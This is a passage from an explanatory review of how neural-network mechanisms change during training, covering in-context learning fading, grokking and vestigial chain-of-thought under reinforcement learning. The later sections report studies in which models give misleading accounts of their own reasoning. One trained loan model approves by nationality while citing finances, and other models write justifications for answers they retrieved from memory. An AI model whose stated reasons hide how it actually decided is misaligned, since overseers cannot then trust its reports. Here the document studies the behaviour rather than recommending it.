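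The model also produced a brief setback in the hybrid just as in-context learning was becoming established. The researchers then re-examined the loss curves of their real network and found a similar dip.

### A setting in which in-context learning persists

If $\mu$ is zero, the hybrid cannot lower the loss further once in-context learning has fully developed, so the network keeps in-context learning, the faster strategy. In the real network, in-context learning is probably handicapped because it has to match two different drawings of the same character, while the hybrid does not. The 2023 paper had suggested a similar handicap. Attention always spreads a little over the other items in a sequence, so copying from a match may never be quite as certain as a memorised answer, and even a small gain in certainty about the right answer lowers cross-entropy loss.

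The researchers therefore changed the training data so that the matching example was exactly the same drawing as the one the network had to label. Each character still had 20 drawings, so memorising the labels was no easier than before. In-context learning now appeared and stayed, and when labels were swapped, the small network followed the ones in its input with close to 100% accuracy. In-context learning also showed no sign of decline in a 12-layer network similar to the one from 2023, though it had not yet completely faded in the ordinary run used for comparison.

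This is good evidence that a small, lasting difference in loss determines which strategy survives. But the long-run outcome is less clear in networks closer to the standard design. When the researchers added MLP layers to the small network and used only five drawings per character, in-context learning faded and then came back.

In general, fading may not require shared layers. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) finds it in one-layer transformers that never develop induction heads, and attributes it to a trade-off between loss and complexity. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* derives fading for kernel regression, a statistical method that has no circuits and compares new cases with old ones using a fixed measure of similarity.

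That paper uses the linear-rule task that Carroll and colleagues studied. With 16 rules in the training data, the method first learns their average. Given more data, it moves from the general solution to one limited to those 16 rules, the same two stages that Carroll and colleagues' transformers go through. The experiments used up to 50,000 training sequences, and the results beyond that are calculated.

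On this account, a learner has the general solution, in-context learning, until it picks up the finer statistical details of the stock of rules, which turn that solution into the specialised one. In-context learning did well in training but was never the best available strategy, because the best possible predictor for the training data considers only the rules in the stock. The paper tested this account on transformers by removing the finer details while keeping the number of rules the same, which delayed memorisation considerably.

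### Whether language models lose it too

In all these experiments, the training data made in-context learning useful but not necessary, whereas ordinary text often requires it. A novel introduces people the model has never read about, and a computer program defines its own variables, so a language model that ignored context would predict both badly. Pre-training should therefore keep reinforcing in-context learning throughout, at least for things the model can't already know. It protects in-context learning less where a model has to choose between the prompt and a familiar association, such as the link between praise and the word "positive", because the two rarely conflict in ordinary text.

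Singh and colleagues ran no experiments on language models in 2023, but they pointed out that language has many words, most of them rare, and that fading was slow in their networks under these conditions. They worried that small models trained for much longer than usual might eventually lose in-context learning without their developers noticing. Regularisation might prevent this, and most language models are trained with weight decay. But the regularisation strengths that worked for Singh and colleagues can't be carried over directly, because they trained with Adam, which, unlike AdamW, rescales an L2 penalty along with the rest of the gradient.

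A 2025 review by Kendiukhov still listed synthetic data as the only setting where researchers had observed the fading. Kapl and colleagues trained networks on Omniglot sequences with labels that changed every time, and all four designs came close to 100% accuracy by one million steps. This confirms that networks learn the strategy when the data require it, but the runs were too short to show that it lasts.

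Tests of finished language models on reversed labels give mixed results. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested could learn reversed labels from examples on tasks about understanding a given text. The subtitle of *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) states that small language models cannot flip their labels. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports severe difficulty on a navigation task with "yes" and "no" reversed, and much less after fine-tuning. A finished model that fails may never have had the ability, so researchers need checkpoints from throughout training to show that the ability faded.

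Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, tested such checkpoints on prompts that can't be solved from memory, because each prompt defines new made-up word endings for "big", "small", "one" and "many". The prompt shows three of the four combinations of size and number on invented words and asks for the fourth. If "big" is -or and "many" is -nak, the answer for "wug" is "wug-or-nak". A model that copies the ending of the most similar example gives the wrong form.

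In OLMo-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, this ability grew over trillions of training tokens rather than fading, at least for this kind of prompt. Between 336 billion and 630 billion tokens, the requested meaning began to influence the answer more than the most similar example did. From about 1.5 trillion tokens, the model did better than chance at choosing among the four possible forms, but it could not reliably write the right form unaided until about 3.6 trillion.

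Of sixteen other series of training checkpoints, four ended above the researchers' accuracy threshold, one partially met it, and eleven stayed below it. In some, the most similar example later regained influence, though only briefly in OLMo-2-13B. The researchers also continued training a smaller model on different texts. It learned to produce the missing form from texts that defined endings and then required it to use them, but not from texts that only contained definitions. This supports the idea that a model learns to use context in the ways its training data require.

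Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested prompts that contradict a familiar association. They gave checkpoints of OLMo3 and Apertus, two families of open models, examples in which positive reviews were labelled "negative" and vice versa. They did the same with topics and emotions, using eight datasets in all. From checkpoint to checkpoint, the models repeatedly switched between following the examples and following the usual meanings. Larger models followed the examples more often, and some small ones hardly ever did.

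Other tests in the same paper show how abrupt such switches can be. One test presents a series of simple sums whose answers happen to run 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the model has to work out the next sum rather than continue the count. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its training loss and standard benchmark results were stable throughout pre-training. A single further training step barely changed the answers, and averaging five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them, so the switches were not just noise between steps.

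As in the Omniglot networks, the language models' use of context changed without any sign in the loss, but here the change kept reversing. Because the ability returned in full after 20 billion tokens, it was probably suppressed rather than lost, though the researchers didn't trace the circuits involved. They suspect that general and shallow mechanisms compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent training data determine which one prevails. In a small follow-up experiment, they continued pre-training on data selected to favour one mechanism or the other, and the models largely settled on the favoured one.

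Such swings can affect what a model learns later. Wen and colleagues gave the same further training in mathematics to two OLMo3 checkpoints, one at 4.5 trillion tokens that had done well across their tests and one at 4.9 trillion that had done badly. The earlier checkpoint then scored 36.3% on a set of difficult science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%.

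## Whether the replacement is simpler or only narrower

When in-context learning faded in the image-labelling networks, a narrower strategy replaced it, probably one with larger parameters. In grokking, a broader strategy with smaller parameters replaces a narrower one, although the training data stay the same in both cases. Researchers' explanations for the two changes overlap, but they haven't yet been reconciled.

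### Grokking in three phases

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* tracked the replacement during training. It trained one-layer transformers on 30% of the 12,769 pairs for 40,000 passes, with strong weight decay. In the main run, the finished network used rotations at only five of the 56 possible speeds, or frequencies. The researchers could therefore take any saved copy of the network and keep only those five frequencies in the output to see how well the rotation method worked alone, or remove them and measure the loss on the training pairs to see how well the memorised answers worked alone.

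| Phase | Passes | Loss with only the five frequencies | Training loss without them | Loss on left-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the network came to rely less on memory and more on rotation to answer the training pairs. Neither the training loss nor the loss on left-out pairs reflected this shift for 8,000 passes. Performance on the left-out pairs improved only during cleanup, when the network lost the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the rotation method on those pairs. The sum of the squared parameters fell during circuit formation and more sharply during cleanup, so the researchers attribute both phases to weight decay.

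By the end of training, what remained outside the five frequencies slightly hurt performance. Deleting it cut the loss by 70%, though the loss was already tiny. When the researchers gave networks enough data, the loss on training pairs and left-out pairs fell together, with no gap between memorising and generalising.

### Two paths to the same output

A small example, constructed here as an illustration, shows how weight decay can drive such a takeover. Suppose that a path through a network has two layers with one weight in each, $u$ and $v$, and produces the output $c\,u\,v$. The constant $c$ measures how much output the path gets from its weights. Weight decay penalises $u^2+v^2$. The cheapest way to produce an output $y$ is with two equal weights of $\sqrt{y/c}$, at a cost of

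$$u^2+v^2=\frac{2y}{c}$$

If the network has two such paths, with $c=1$ in the first and $c=4$ in the second, and the task requires a total output of 4, the penalty is 8 using only the first path and 2 using only the second. As in the earlier mixture of two-layer circuits, each shift of output from the first path to the second lowers the penalty without changing the training loss.

The second path can grow even while the first supplies nearly all the output. Let $h$ be the pull of the loss towards more output, and $\lambda$ the strength of weight decay. If the two weights in a path are equal, they grow at a relative rate of $hc-\lambda$, where $c$ is 1 for the first path and 4 for the second. When the first path supplies the whole output and has stopped changing, $h$ equals $\lambda$, so the second path's weights grow at a rate of $4\lambda-\lambda=3\lambda$, however small they are, provided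 they aren't exactly zero. Once the second path has taken over, $h$ is only $\lambda/4$, and the first path's weights shrink at a rate of $\tfrac34\lambda$.

With a learning rate of 0.001 and $\lambda=1$, the second path's weights take roughly 2,300 steps to grow from 0.001 to 1. The first path's weights then halve about every 920 steps. The clock networks used the same two settings but were trained with AdamW, so only the order of events carries over. Slow growth that doesn't affect the output comes first, followed by cleanup. Halving the weight decay doubles both times but doesn't change which path dominates. The researchers likewise found that networks took much longer to grok with weaker weight decay.

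The constant $c$ depends only on outputs for the training data, so the path that takes over could be more general or narrower than the one it replaces.

### When memorising is cheaper

Varma and colleagues call a mechanism efficient if it produces large raw scores from small parameters, which is the role of $c$ in the example. A lookup table should become less efficient with every answer it stores, while the rotation method should stay equally efficient because it already covers new pairs.

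To measure memorising alone, the researchers trained networks on random answers, which follow no rule. As the number of examples grew, these networks needed larger parameters to reach the same scores, while networks that relied almost entirely on rotation needed the same parameter size. Efficiency varied considerably between runs, and the most efficient memorising networks were more efficient than the rotation method.

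This is why Varma and colleagues expect ungrokking below a critical dataset size. They ran the ungrokking experiment at seven dataset sizes, with ten networks at each. The theory predicts that accuracy will drop sharply as the dataset shrinks and that the final accuracy won't depend on the strength of weight decay, just as $\lambda$ doesn't decide the winner in the two-path example. Ordinary accounts of catastrophic forgetting make neither prediction. Both predictions held on the clock task, and networks also ungrokked on many other small arithmetic and symbolic tasks.

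After ungrokking on 800 to 1,000 pairs, about 6% to 8% of the full set, networks still answered around 70% of the left-out pairs correctly. A fresh network needed about 2,000 pairs to reach the same accuracy. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because the starting point affects which circuits training finds. Once a network has learned a general mechanism, the mechanism can therefore partly survive on data from which a new network would hardly learn it. However, part of the difference may come from stopping the fresh networks too early.

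Their experiments on fresh networks near the critical size provide some evidence for that. They trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, and at least six ended with middling accuracy on left-out pairs. Many others stayed there for millions of passes before generalising fully. One network trained on 1,532 pairs remained at about 55% for ten million passes, then reached 100% as its parameters suddenly shrank. The researchers suspect it had found a more efficient version of the rotation method.

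In the two-path example, the better path eventually produces the whole output. Varma and colleagues show that in a similar model the best solution may instead be a mixture of both paths, depending on how fast the output grows with the parameters. The intermediate accuracies after ungrokking suggest that real networks can also end up with a mixture.

### Trading loss against complexity

Efficiency doesn't explain why the linear-rule transformers switched from a general solution to one that appears more complex. In 2025, two groups proposed that networks trade off loss against complexity, and that this tradeoff changes during training.

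A simplified version with invented numbers shows the idea. Suppose that the cost of a solution is its loss added up over all the examples processed so far, plus a one-off charge for complexity:

$$\text{cost}=n\times\text{loss}+\text{complexity}$$

A general solution might have a loss of 0.30 and a complexity of 50, while a specialised one might have a loss of 0.25 and a complexity of 250.

| Examples processed | General solution | Specialised solution |
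|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 350 | 500 |
| 4,000 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| 10,000 | 3,050 | 2,750 |

The general solution has the lower combined loss and complexity penalty up to 4,000 examples, and the specialised solution has the lower total after that. The specialised solution's loss is only 0.05 lower per example, but that difference adds up over more examples while the complexity penalty stays fixed. Longer training can therefore favour a solution that is both more complex and narrower.

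*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* turns this idea into numerical predictions. It models a transformer's output as a weighted average of two ideal methods, one that considers only the tasks in training and one that covers every task of that kind. The logarithm of the odds in favour of the specialised method is

$$\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\Delta K$$

where $N$ is the number of training steps, $\Delta L$ is the specialised method's advantage in loss, and $\Delta K$ is the penalty for its extra complexity. The exponent means that each further step counts for less than the one before. If the saving in the invented example grew with the square root of the number of examples, the switch would come at 16 million examples instead of 4,000.

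The researchers tested the formula on three tasks, including the linear-rule task and one in which the network estimates the mix of balls in an urn. They estimated each method's complexity by compressing the code and data it needs. After they fitted three constants to the transformers' outputs, the formula predicted those outputs closely, even in training conditions left out of the fit. On linear rules, it accounted for 97% of the variation on average. It also predicted that the time before specialisation would grow more than proportionally with the number of tasks, and the urn experiments confirmed this.

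This is strong evidence about how the outputs change, at least where only two methods matter. It is weaker evidence about complexity itself, because one of the three constants adjusts how much complexity counts. The researchers also assume a simple relation between compressed file size and complexity inside a transformer, which they call a crucial limitation.

Carroll and colleagues use a theory of Bayesian inference in which complexity is multiplied by the logarithm of the number of examples. With the same invented numbers, the switch would happen at about 42,600 examples. They use the theory only for qualitative predictions, since gradient descent isn't Bayesian inference. As they added rules to the training data, the specialised solution's advantage in loss shrank and its measured complexity rose, as their explanation requires. But the complexity stopped rising above 32 rules, which surprised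 them.

The theory also implies that the general solution should always give way eventually, yet with 362 rules or more, Carroll and colleagues' transformers reached it and kept it. They suggest that the networks may have lacked capacity, training time or the ability to keep learning, or that gradient descent may not behave as the theory predicts. The urn experiments support the explanation that training was too short, because even with many tasks the transformers kept moving slowly towards the specialised method. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* adds that if the two methods give nearly the same outputs, the switch could take longer than any realistic amount of training.

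Neither version explains why a clock network memorises first. Memorising the answers takes more parameters than rotation, so a trade-off that favours simplicity at first should produce rotation from the beginning. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their main formula doesn't cover changes that reduce complexity, although they think smaller terms in the theory might. Varma and colleagues argue that the network memorises first because it learns to memorise faster than it learns to rotate. When they simulated both mechanisms being learned at the same speed, the delay before rotation disappeared.

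The two kinds of account also have different implications for very long training. In Varma and colleagues' account, weight decay penalises parameter size at a fixed rate, and further training only brings the network closer to a fixed balance. Strong enough regularisation could then preserve a general solution permanently. If, as in the other kind of account, complexity matters less as training continues, regularisation may only delay the switch. The image-labelling networks that kept in-context learning under regularisation fit either account, because their training ended too early to show whether it would later decline.

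### Learning signals that hold weight in place

Weight decay removes surplus only if nothing keeps restoring it. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, tested this with nine learning rules, which are ways of working out how to change the parameters. The task was addition on a 31-hour clock, with three runs per rule. Every network learned its training pairs perfectly. The networks later grokked under five of the rules, but under the other four they still failed on nearly all left-out pairs after 15,000 passes.

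Two of the failing rules are forms of feedback alignment, which sends error signals back through fixed random connections instead of the network's own. A third keeps the sign of each slope but not its size. The fourth, which the researchers built as a test, adds a nearly constant random push at right angles to the gradient. The networks grokked when the researchers drew a new random push at every step, and also when the push stayed fixed but faded as the training loss fell.

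The explanation depends on the directions in which parameters can move without changing any training output. The true gradient of the loss has no component in these directions, so weight decay can shrink the parameters along them unopposed. A learning signal that isn't a true gradient may push along them. If $v$ is the amount of weight in one such direction and $b$ is a steady push, then

$$\frac{dv}{dt}=b-\lambda v$$

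and $v$ settles at $b/\lambda$ instead of zero. Against a weight decay of 0.001, a push of only 0.03 holds a weight of 30 in place. A push that changes direction at random mostly cancels out, and one that fades away lets the weight decay.

This calculation treats the directions as fixed, but they change during training in a real network, so Sager and colleagues measured how much weight the networks had in such directions. By the end of training, the average was between 5.3 and 8.5 for the rules that grokked, and between 26 and 135 for those that only memorised. The two groups already differed at 300 passes, when every network still failed on left-out pairs.

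The measurement doesn't give a general threshold, however. With very weak weight decay, networks trained under the standard rule still grokked, even though at 300 passes they had more unused weight than some networks that never generalised. The nine rules also differ in other ways, so changing just one of them gives better evidence. As the researchers reduced the sideways push in their own rule, unused weight fell and final accuracy on left-out pairs rose from zero to 98%.

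Surplus in these networks could last through thousands of passes without helping with any training answer, which matters for the wear view. How long it lasts depends on the learning rule as well as the loss and weight decay.

### Fewer neurons or smaller parameters

Whether a replacement counts as simpler can depend on the measure. Sager and colleagues trained networks under a standard rule and found that they used the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer, judged by the size of each neuron's outgoing weights. When they rescaled the gradients to give every neuron a signal of the same size, the networks used about 254. Both kinds of network added by rotation and had nearly the same training loss and total parameter size. Accuracy on left-out pairs was 99.8% under the standard rule and 97.6% with equal signals.

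Under the standard rule, the network's outgoing weights were spread almost evenly over all the neurons just after it had fitted the training data. They became concentrated on fewer neurons between then and when the network generalised. Switching a finished network to equal signals reversed this. Its outgoing weights were spread almost evenly again within 300 passes, while its accuracy stayed above 98%. A shrinking number of active neurons is therefore poor evidence that a network has changed to a simpler method.

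The concentrated network also learned subtraction faster, in about 640 passes, against 1,540 for the evenly spread network and 1,410 for a new one. When the researchers removed its nearly unused neurons beforehand, it took almost twice as long. In Joudaki and colleagues' account, simplification leaves a network with frozen or duplicated units that can't learn anything new. In this network, the nearly unused neurons could still learn, so the same kind of internal simplification left useful spare capacity.

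Standard language-model training may not produce much of this concentration. In a small language model with 30 million parameters, about 24% of the MLP units ended up nearly unused when the model was trained with Adam and an L2 penalty. With AdamW, which most large language models use, the share was below 1%.

### Regularisation, data diversity and length of training

The evidence on whether grokking needs regularisation is mixed. In Sager and colleagues' experiments, all the networks with weight decay between 0.0001 and 0.003 generalised within 15,000 passes, but none of the five without weight decay did. At 0.01, the networks couldn't fit the training pairs. The networks in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* also failed to grok without some form of regularisation.

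De Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025), in *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, trained two-layer transformers for a million steps without weight decay. On modular division, training errors disappeared after about 5,000 steps, and the network generalised fully after about 100,000. The shorter experiments may have stopped too soon, although their tasks and networks also differed. De Mello Koch and Ghosh also found that the amount of information about the inputs in the hidden layers first increased, then decreased as generalisation improved. They interpret this as a slow phase of compression.

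In the two-path example, the second path can still gain on the first without weight decay, because its weights grow four times as fast in relative terms. Under plain gradient descent this would take impossibly long, because for the second path's weights to grow a thousandfold, the first path's output would have to grow about thirtyfold, and by then the gradient of the loss would be practically zero. Adam would be faster because it rescales small gradients. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent has some further effect that favours efficient circuits. Any such effect doesn't reliably protect general behaviour, since Prakash and Martin's clock networks lost much of their accuracy on left-out pairs when they trained for a very long time without weight decay.

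Weight decay doesn't reliably protect against this either, as ungrokking shows. More varied data make the narrow solution harder to store, and on the linear-rule task they also reduce its advantage in loss. But variety helps only if it adds something that the narrow mechanism must store separately. This would explain why more characters slowed the fading of in-context learning in the image-labelling networks, while more drawings of each character, which add no labels to memorise, sped it up.

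Longer training can favour either solution, depending on whether the narrower one has a lower training loss. If it doesn't, and the general solution needs smaller parameters, weight decay has more time to remove the narrower one. If the narrower solution fits the training data slightly better, that advantage has more time to add up.

Network size may also matter, but the evidence conflicts. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, transformers with wider MLP layers were more likely to memorise, as if complexity were penalised less. Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning faded more slowly in wider networks. The two groups widened different parts of the transformer, so both results could be right.

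Large language models are harder to judge because nobody can list the competing solutions for most of their behaviour. The clock network may change suddenly because, as Shah suggested, there is no intermediate solution between memorising and the true rule. Varma and colleagues expect a realistic model to contain many kinds of circuit that vary widely in efficiency and learning speed. If so, one mechanism could replace another piece by piece, and accuracy on new inputs might change too gradually for anyone to notice a switch.

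## Reasoning that is rewarded but no longer used

When a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers, part of its mechanism is visible in the text. Researchers can delete or change the written steps and see whether the answer changes, which is much easier than tracing a circuit. In most reinforcement learning for reasoning, a program checks only the final answer, so the steps are rewarded only when the answer that follows them is correct. If the model learns to reach those answers without the steps, it no longer needs to use the reasoning it writes.

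In *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Caleb Biddulph (2025) argues that models often stop using their reasoning but usually keep writing it. He compares the leftover text to vestigial organs, which remain after they have lost their function.

### Approving the Canadians

In Biddulph's main example, from *Do models say what they learn?* (2025), Andy Arditi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model to assess applications for a $5,000 loan. Each application gave the applicant's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. The prompt asked for a step-by-step analysis and then a recommendation, but did not mention that the correct recommendation depended only on nationality. Every Canadian was to be approved and every American rejected. The model could earn up to 2 points for a correct recommendation, another 0.5 for laying out the response properly, and another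 0.5 for giving a valid recommendation.

The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps. On 2,000 new applications it followed the rule 99.5% of the time, yet it never gave nationality as a reason. It cited the applicants' finances instead, and its arguments changed to fit the decision. For example, the model called it a minor concern that a Canadian spent $1,090 a year more than he earned, but found a high risk of default for an American with the same figures.

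Biddulph's explanation is that early in training, the model writes some analysis and happens to approve a Canadian, which is rewarded. The reward makes the whole response more likely, including the analysis, whether or not the analysis affected the decision. Over many such rewards the model learns to approve Canadians, which it could do either by writing the rule down or by applying it directly when it produces the recommendation. Writing it down helps at first, because a model that has just written "approve Canadians" is more likely to do so. Once the model can apply the rule directly, responses with and without that sentence earn the same reward. Training then no longer favours one kind of analysis over another, so the model keeps writing more or less what it wrote before.

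Arditi and colleagues found some support for this when they tried other rules, based on attributes such as income or education. After training, the model tended to use an attribute more if using it in the analysis had correlated with correct answers before training, and less if it had correlated with wrong ones. The changes were modest. Another language model judged whether an analysis used the attribute, which is often a matter of interpretation.

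### With the reasoning removed

Biddulph predicted that the trained model would give similar recommendations if it had to answer immediately. Arditi tested this by starting each response at the point where the recommendation begins.

| Condition | Recommendations that follow the rule |
|---|---|
| Model writes its analysis first | 99.5% |
| Immediate answer, original prompt | 73.6% |
| Immediate answer, prompt that asks only for a recommendation | 81.3% |

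About half the applicants are Canadian, so guessing would score around 50%. The model therefore kept roughly half to two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. Biddulph concludes that the reasoning is vestigial and blames the drop on the unfamiliar format. His explanation is plausible, since changing the prompt alone recovered almost eight points, but the model may still have needed the text for some applicants.

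An experiment in the original study suggests instead that the model did use its written analysis. Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 responses whose analysis didn't mention nationality, switched the nationality in the application, and kept the analysis word for word. If the model had based its decision directly on the application, nearly all the recommendations should have flipped, but about 85% stayed the same. When the model was free to add to the analysis, 75% stayed the same.

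A commenter suggested how both results could be true. The model decides based on the applicant's nationality, writes an analysis that favours that decision, and then takes its recommendation from the analysis, because that is easier than finding one word in the application. Arditi agreed that the model seems to use its reasoning as a cache. On this account, the model no longer decides by weighing income against expenses, but the text still affects the answer, although the model can often manage without it.

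The analyses look much as they did before training, but something else now determines the decision, so the mechanism has changed. The model apparently never reasoned openly about nationality, so this is not a case of such reasoning eroding.

### Why the text stays

The covariance formula from the boat example shows when useless text should disappear. Let $L$ be the length of the reasoning, $R$ the reward for the answer, and $c$ a penalty for each token. The average length then changes in proportion to

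$$\mathrm{Cov}(L,\,R-cL)=\mathrm{Cov}(L,R)-c\,\mathrm{Var}(L)$$

Without a penalty, only the first term remains, and it is close to zero once the loan model gets nearly every recommendation right. The loan experiment also encouraged the model to keep writing analyses by rewarding the proper layout, which included a reasoning section, and by using a KL penalty to pull the model towards its original version, which also wrote them. The experiment used no weight decay.

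A length penalty makes the second term negative whenever length varies. The text should then shrink until further cuts would lose too many correct answers. Under GRPO, even a tiny penalty can have a large effect if it is applied before the rewards are divided by their standard deviation. When all eight answers to a question are right, their rewards differ only by length, so the division cancels the penalty coefficient $c$ and the shortest answer gets a full-sized advantage. Biddulph expects that a loan model trained with a length penalty would eventually write no reasoning.

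Response length can change for other reasons too. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) reports that a short second stage of training on solvable problems made responses much shorter, while accuracy stayed the same or improved. Wand AI's *From Prolixity to Precision*, a company blog post, reports that responses grew longer when the model trained on problems it never solved. Every response received the same negative reward, but the loss averaged it over the response's tokens, so longer responses had a smaller penalty per token.

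### An objection about ordinary training

A commenter on Biddulph's post doubted that vestigial reasoning would survive if developers push hard for shorter reasoning, the test inputs resemble the training inputs, and the reward depends only on the outcome. The commenter expected training to remove most tokens that don't help, and thought Biddulph's examples each broke one of these conditions. Some used unfamiliar test inputs, and one also penalised certain content in the reasoning. The commenter added that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reasons at excessive length because its developers used no length penalty.

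Biddulph agreed that a length penalty would probably fix the problem, but questioned whether the inputs in one of his examples were unfamiliar. The loan experiment roughly meets the second and third conditions, because Arditi tested the model on the same kind of applications it had trained on, and only the layout and the recommendation earned reward. So this part of the dispute is mostly about whether developers penalise length. A penalty would remove the leftover text, but the model would still have learned to decide without using it.

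Another commenter asked about tasks too long to do in one go, such as a 20-line proof. Biddulph replied that a model might learn to do five lines at a time internally and still write out all 20.

### Tasks that need the written steps

How much of a model's written reasoning can become vestigial depends on the task. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do in sequence before it writes a token. Each written token gives it another pass. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) uses this limit to work out which tasks a model could in principle do without written reasoning. If a task's steps can run in parallel, removing the written reasoning need not hurt performance. If each step needs the result of the one before and the chain is long enough, training can't teach the model to do all of it internally, so the model must still use some of its written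 steps to solve the task.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how much a model's reasoning matters before and after reinforcement learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 tasks, such as geometry problems and matrix puzzles. To score a response, they cut the reasoning off after each of its $T$ tokens and forced an answer. They then compared $p_k$, the probability of the model's final answer after $k$ tokens, with $p_T$, its probability after the full reasoning:

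$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which here is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. A score near zero means the model was about as likely to give its answer before reasoning as after.

The score fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and 18 ended below 0.1. On one matrix puzzle, the model's accuracy could improve while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. The researchers also trained the model to answer directly, without reasoning. This did about 5 percentage points better on tasks where the reasoning ended up having little effect on the answer and giving an outside reader little help in working it out. On the other tasks, training with reasoning did 18 points better.

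This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can erode the role of written reasoning, because it compares the same model before and after training. But many of the tasks had low scores to begin with. In those cases, training failed to build a working mechanism more than it eroded one.

Unused reasoning also doesn't prove that a model can do a task well without it. On eight tasks where the reasoning score was close to zero, reinforcement learning alone levelled off at about 30% accuracy. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions from a stronger model, its reasoning affected its answers much more during the later reinforcement learning, and with enough of these examples accuracy reached 50% to 63%. Another experiment added the reasoning score to the reward. The model then relied more on its reasoning and was about as accurate as before, so the reward for correct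 answers had not determined how the model produced them.

A model can stop using its reasoning when it has memorised the answers. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) examined reinforcement learning on mathematics problems that the model had seen in earlier training. Afterwards, in about half the cases, the model retrieved the answer first and then wrote reasoning to justify it. The mechanism has changed in these cases, and it probably works on fewer problems, since a remembered answer does not help with a new one.

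*Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (Singh, Singha and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller sequence in which reasoning first gets longer as accuracy improves, then shrinks, and eventually the model does as well with reasoning turned off as with it on. As the reasoning shrinks, performance on other tasks falls. If this is right, reasoning text can disappear even when the reward depends only on the answer. The paper shows these results only in charts and lists its models inconsistently, so it is weak evidence for a general pattern.

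The same split between easy and hard tasks appears in much larger models. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) interrupted DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B at different points in their reasoning and forced an answer. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the forced answers were already accurate near the start. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, they started close to chance and improved gradually. The researchers could cut 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy, by using the models' internal activity to decide when to stop. Smaller models needed more of their reasoning on the same MMLU questions, so how easy a task is depends on the model.

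Altering the reasoning gives similar results. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct solutions by Gemma-2-9B, changed one step in each, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue.

| Test | Model's normal accuracy | Wrong answers after one altered step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

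Jia and Mu altered numbers and operations on GSM8K but wording on the other tests, so they also ran the missing combinations. Changing the wording on GSM8K led to wrong answers 6.5% of the time, while changing numbers in the hard set's multi-step arithmetic did so 64.5% of the time. Difficulty therefore mattered much more than the kind of change. However, alterations may be more likely to cause wrong answers on harder problems, whatever the model was using its text for. A model that recovers from a false step may also have read and corrected it, which is still a way of using the text.

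Two other papers are consistent with this. *DyCon* (2026) found that cutting reasoning short does much less harm on GSM8K than on hard problems. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models growing portions of a written solution and found that accuracy rose mainly because of the relevant content, not the extra length.

Even when a task needs written steps, some of the text can be useless. In *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, some models trained on mathematics reached high accuracy while writing many nonsensical tokens. Their output usually also contained a small amount of readable working that solved the problem.

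### Fewer ways to be right

Reinforcement learning may also reduce the range of solutions a model produces. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $q$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-q)^k$. Two problems with invented success rates show how a model can improve at one attempt and get worse at many:

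| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell while the share solved in one attempt rose.

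Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores when they were given many attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest problems. The base model had produced at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 very hard GSM8K problems that it had answered correctly at least once. The base models could also already produce the solutions that the trained models gave. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes good solutions more frequent without adding new ones. They found that training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, could expand the range of problems a model can solve.

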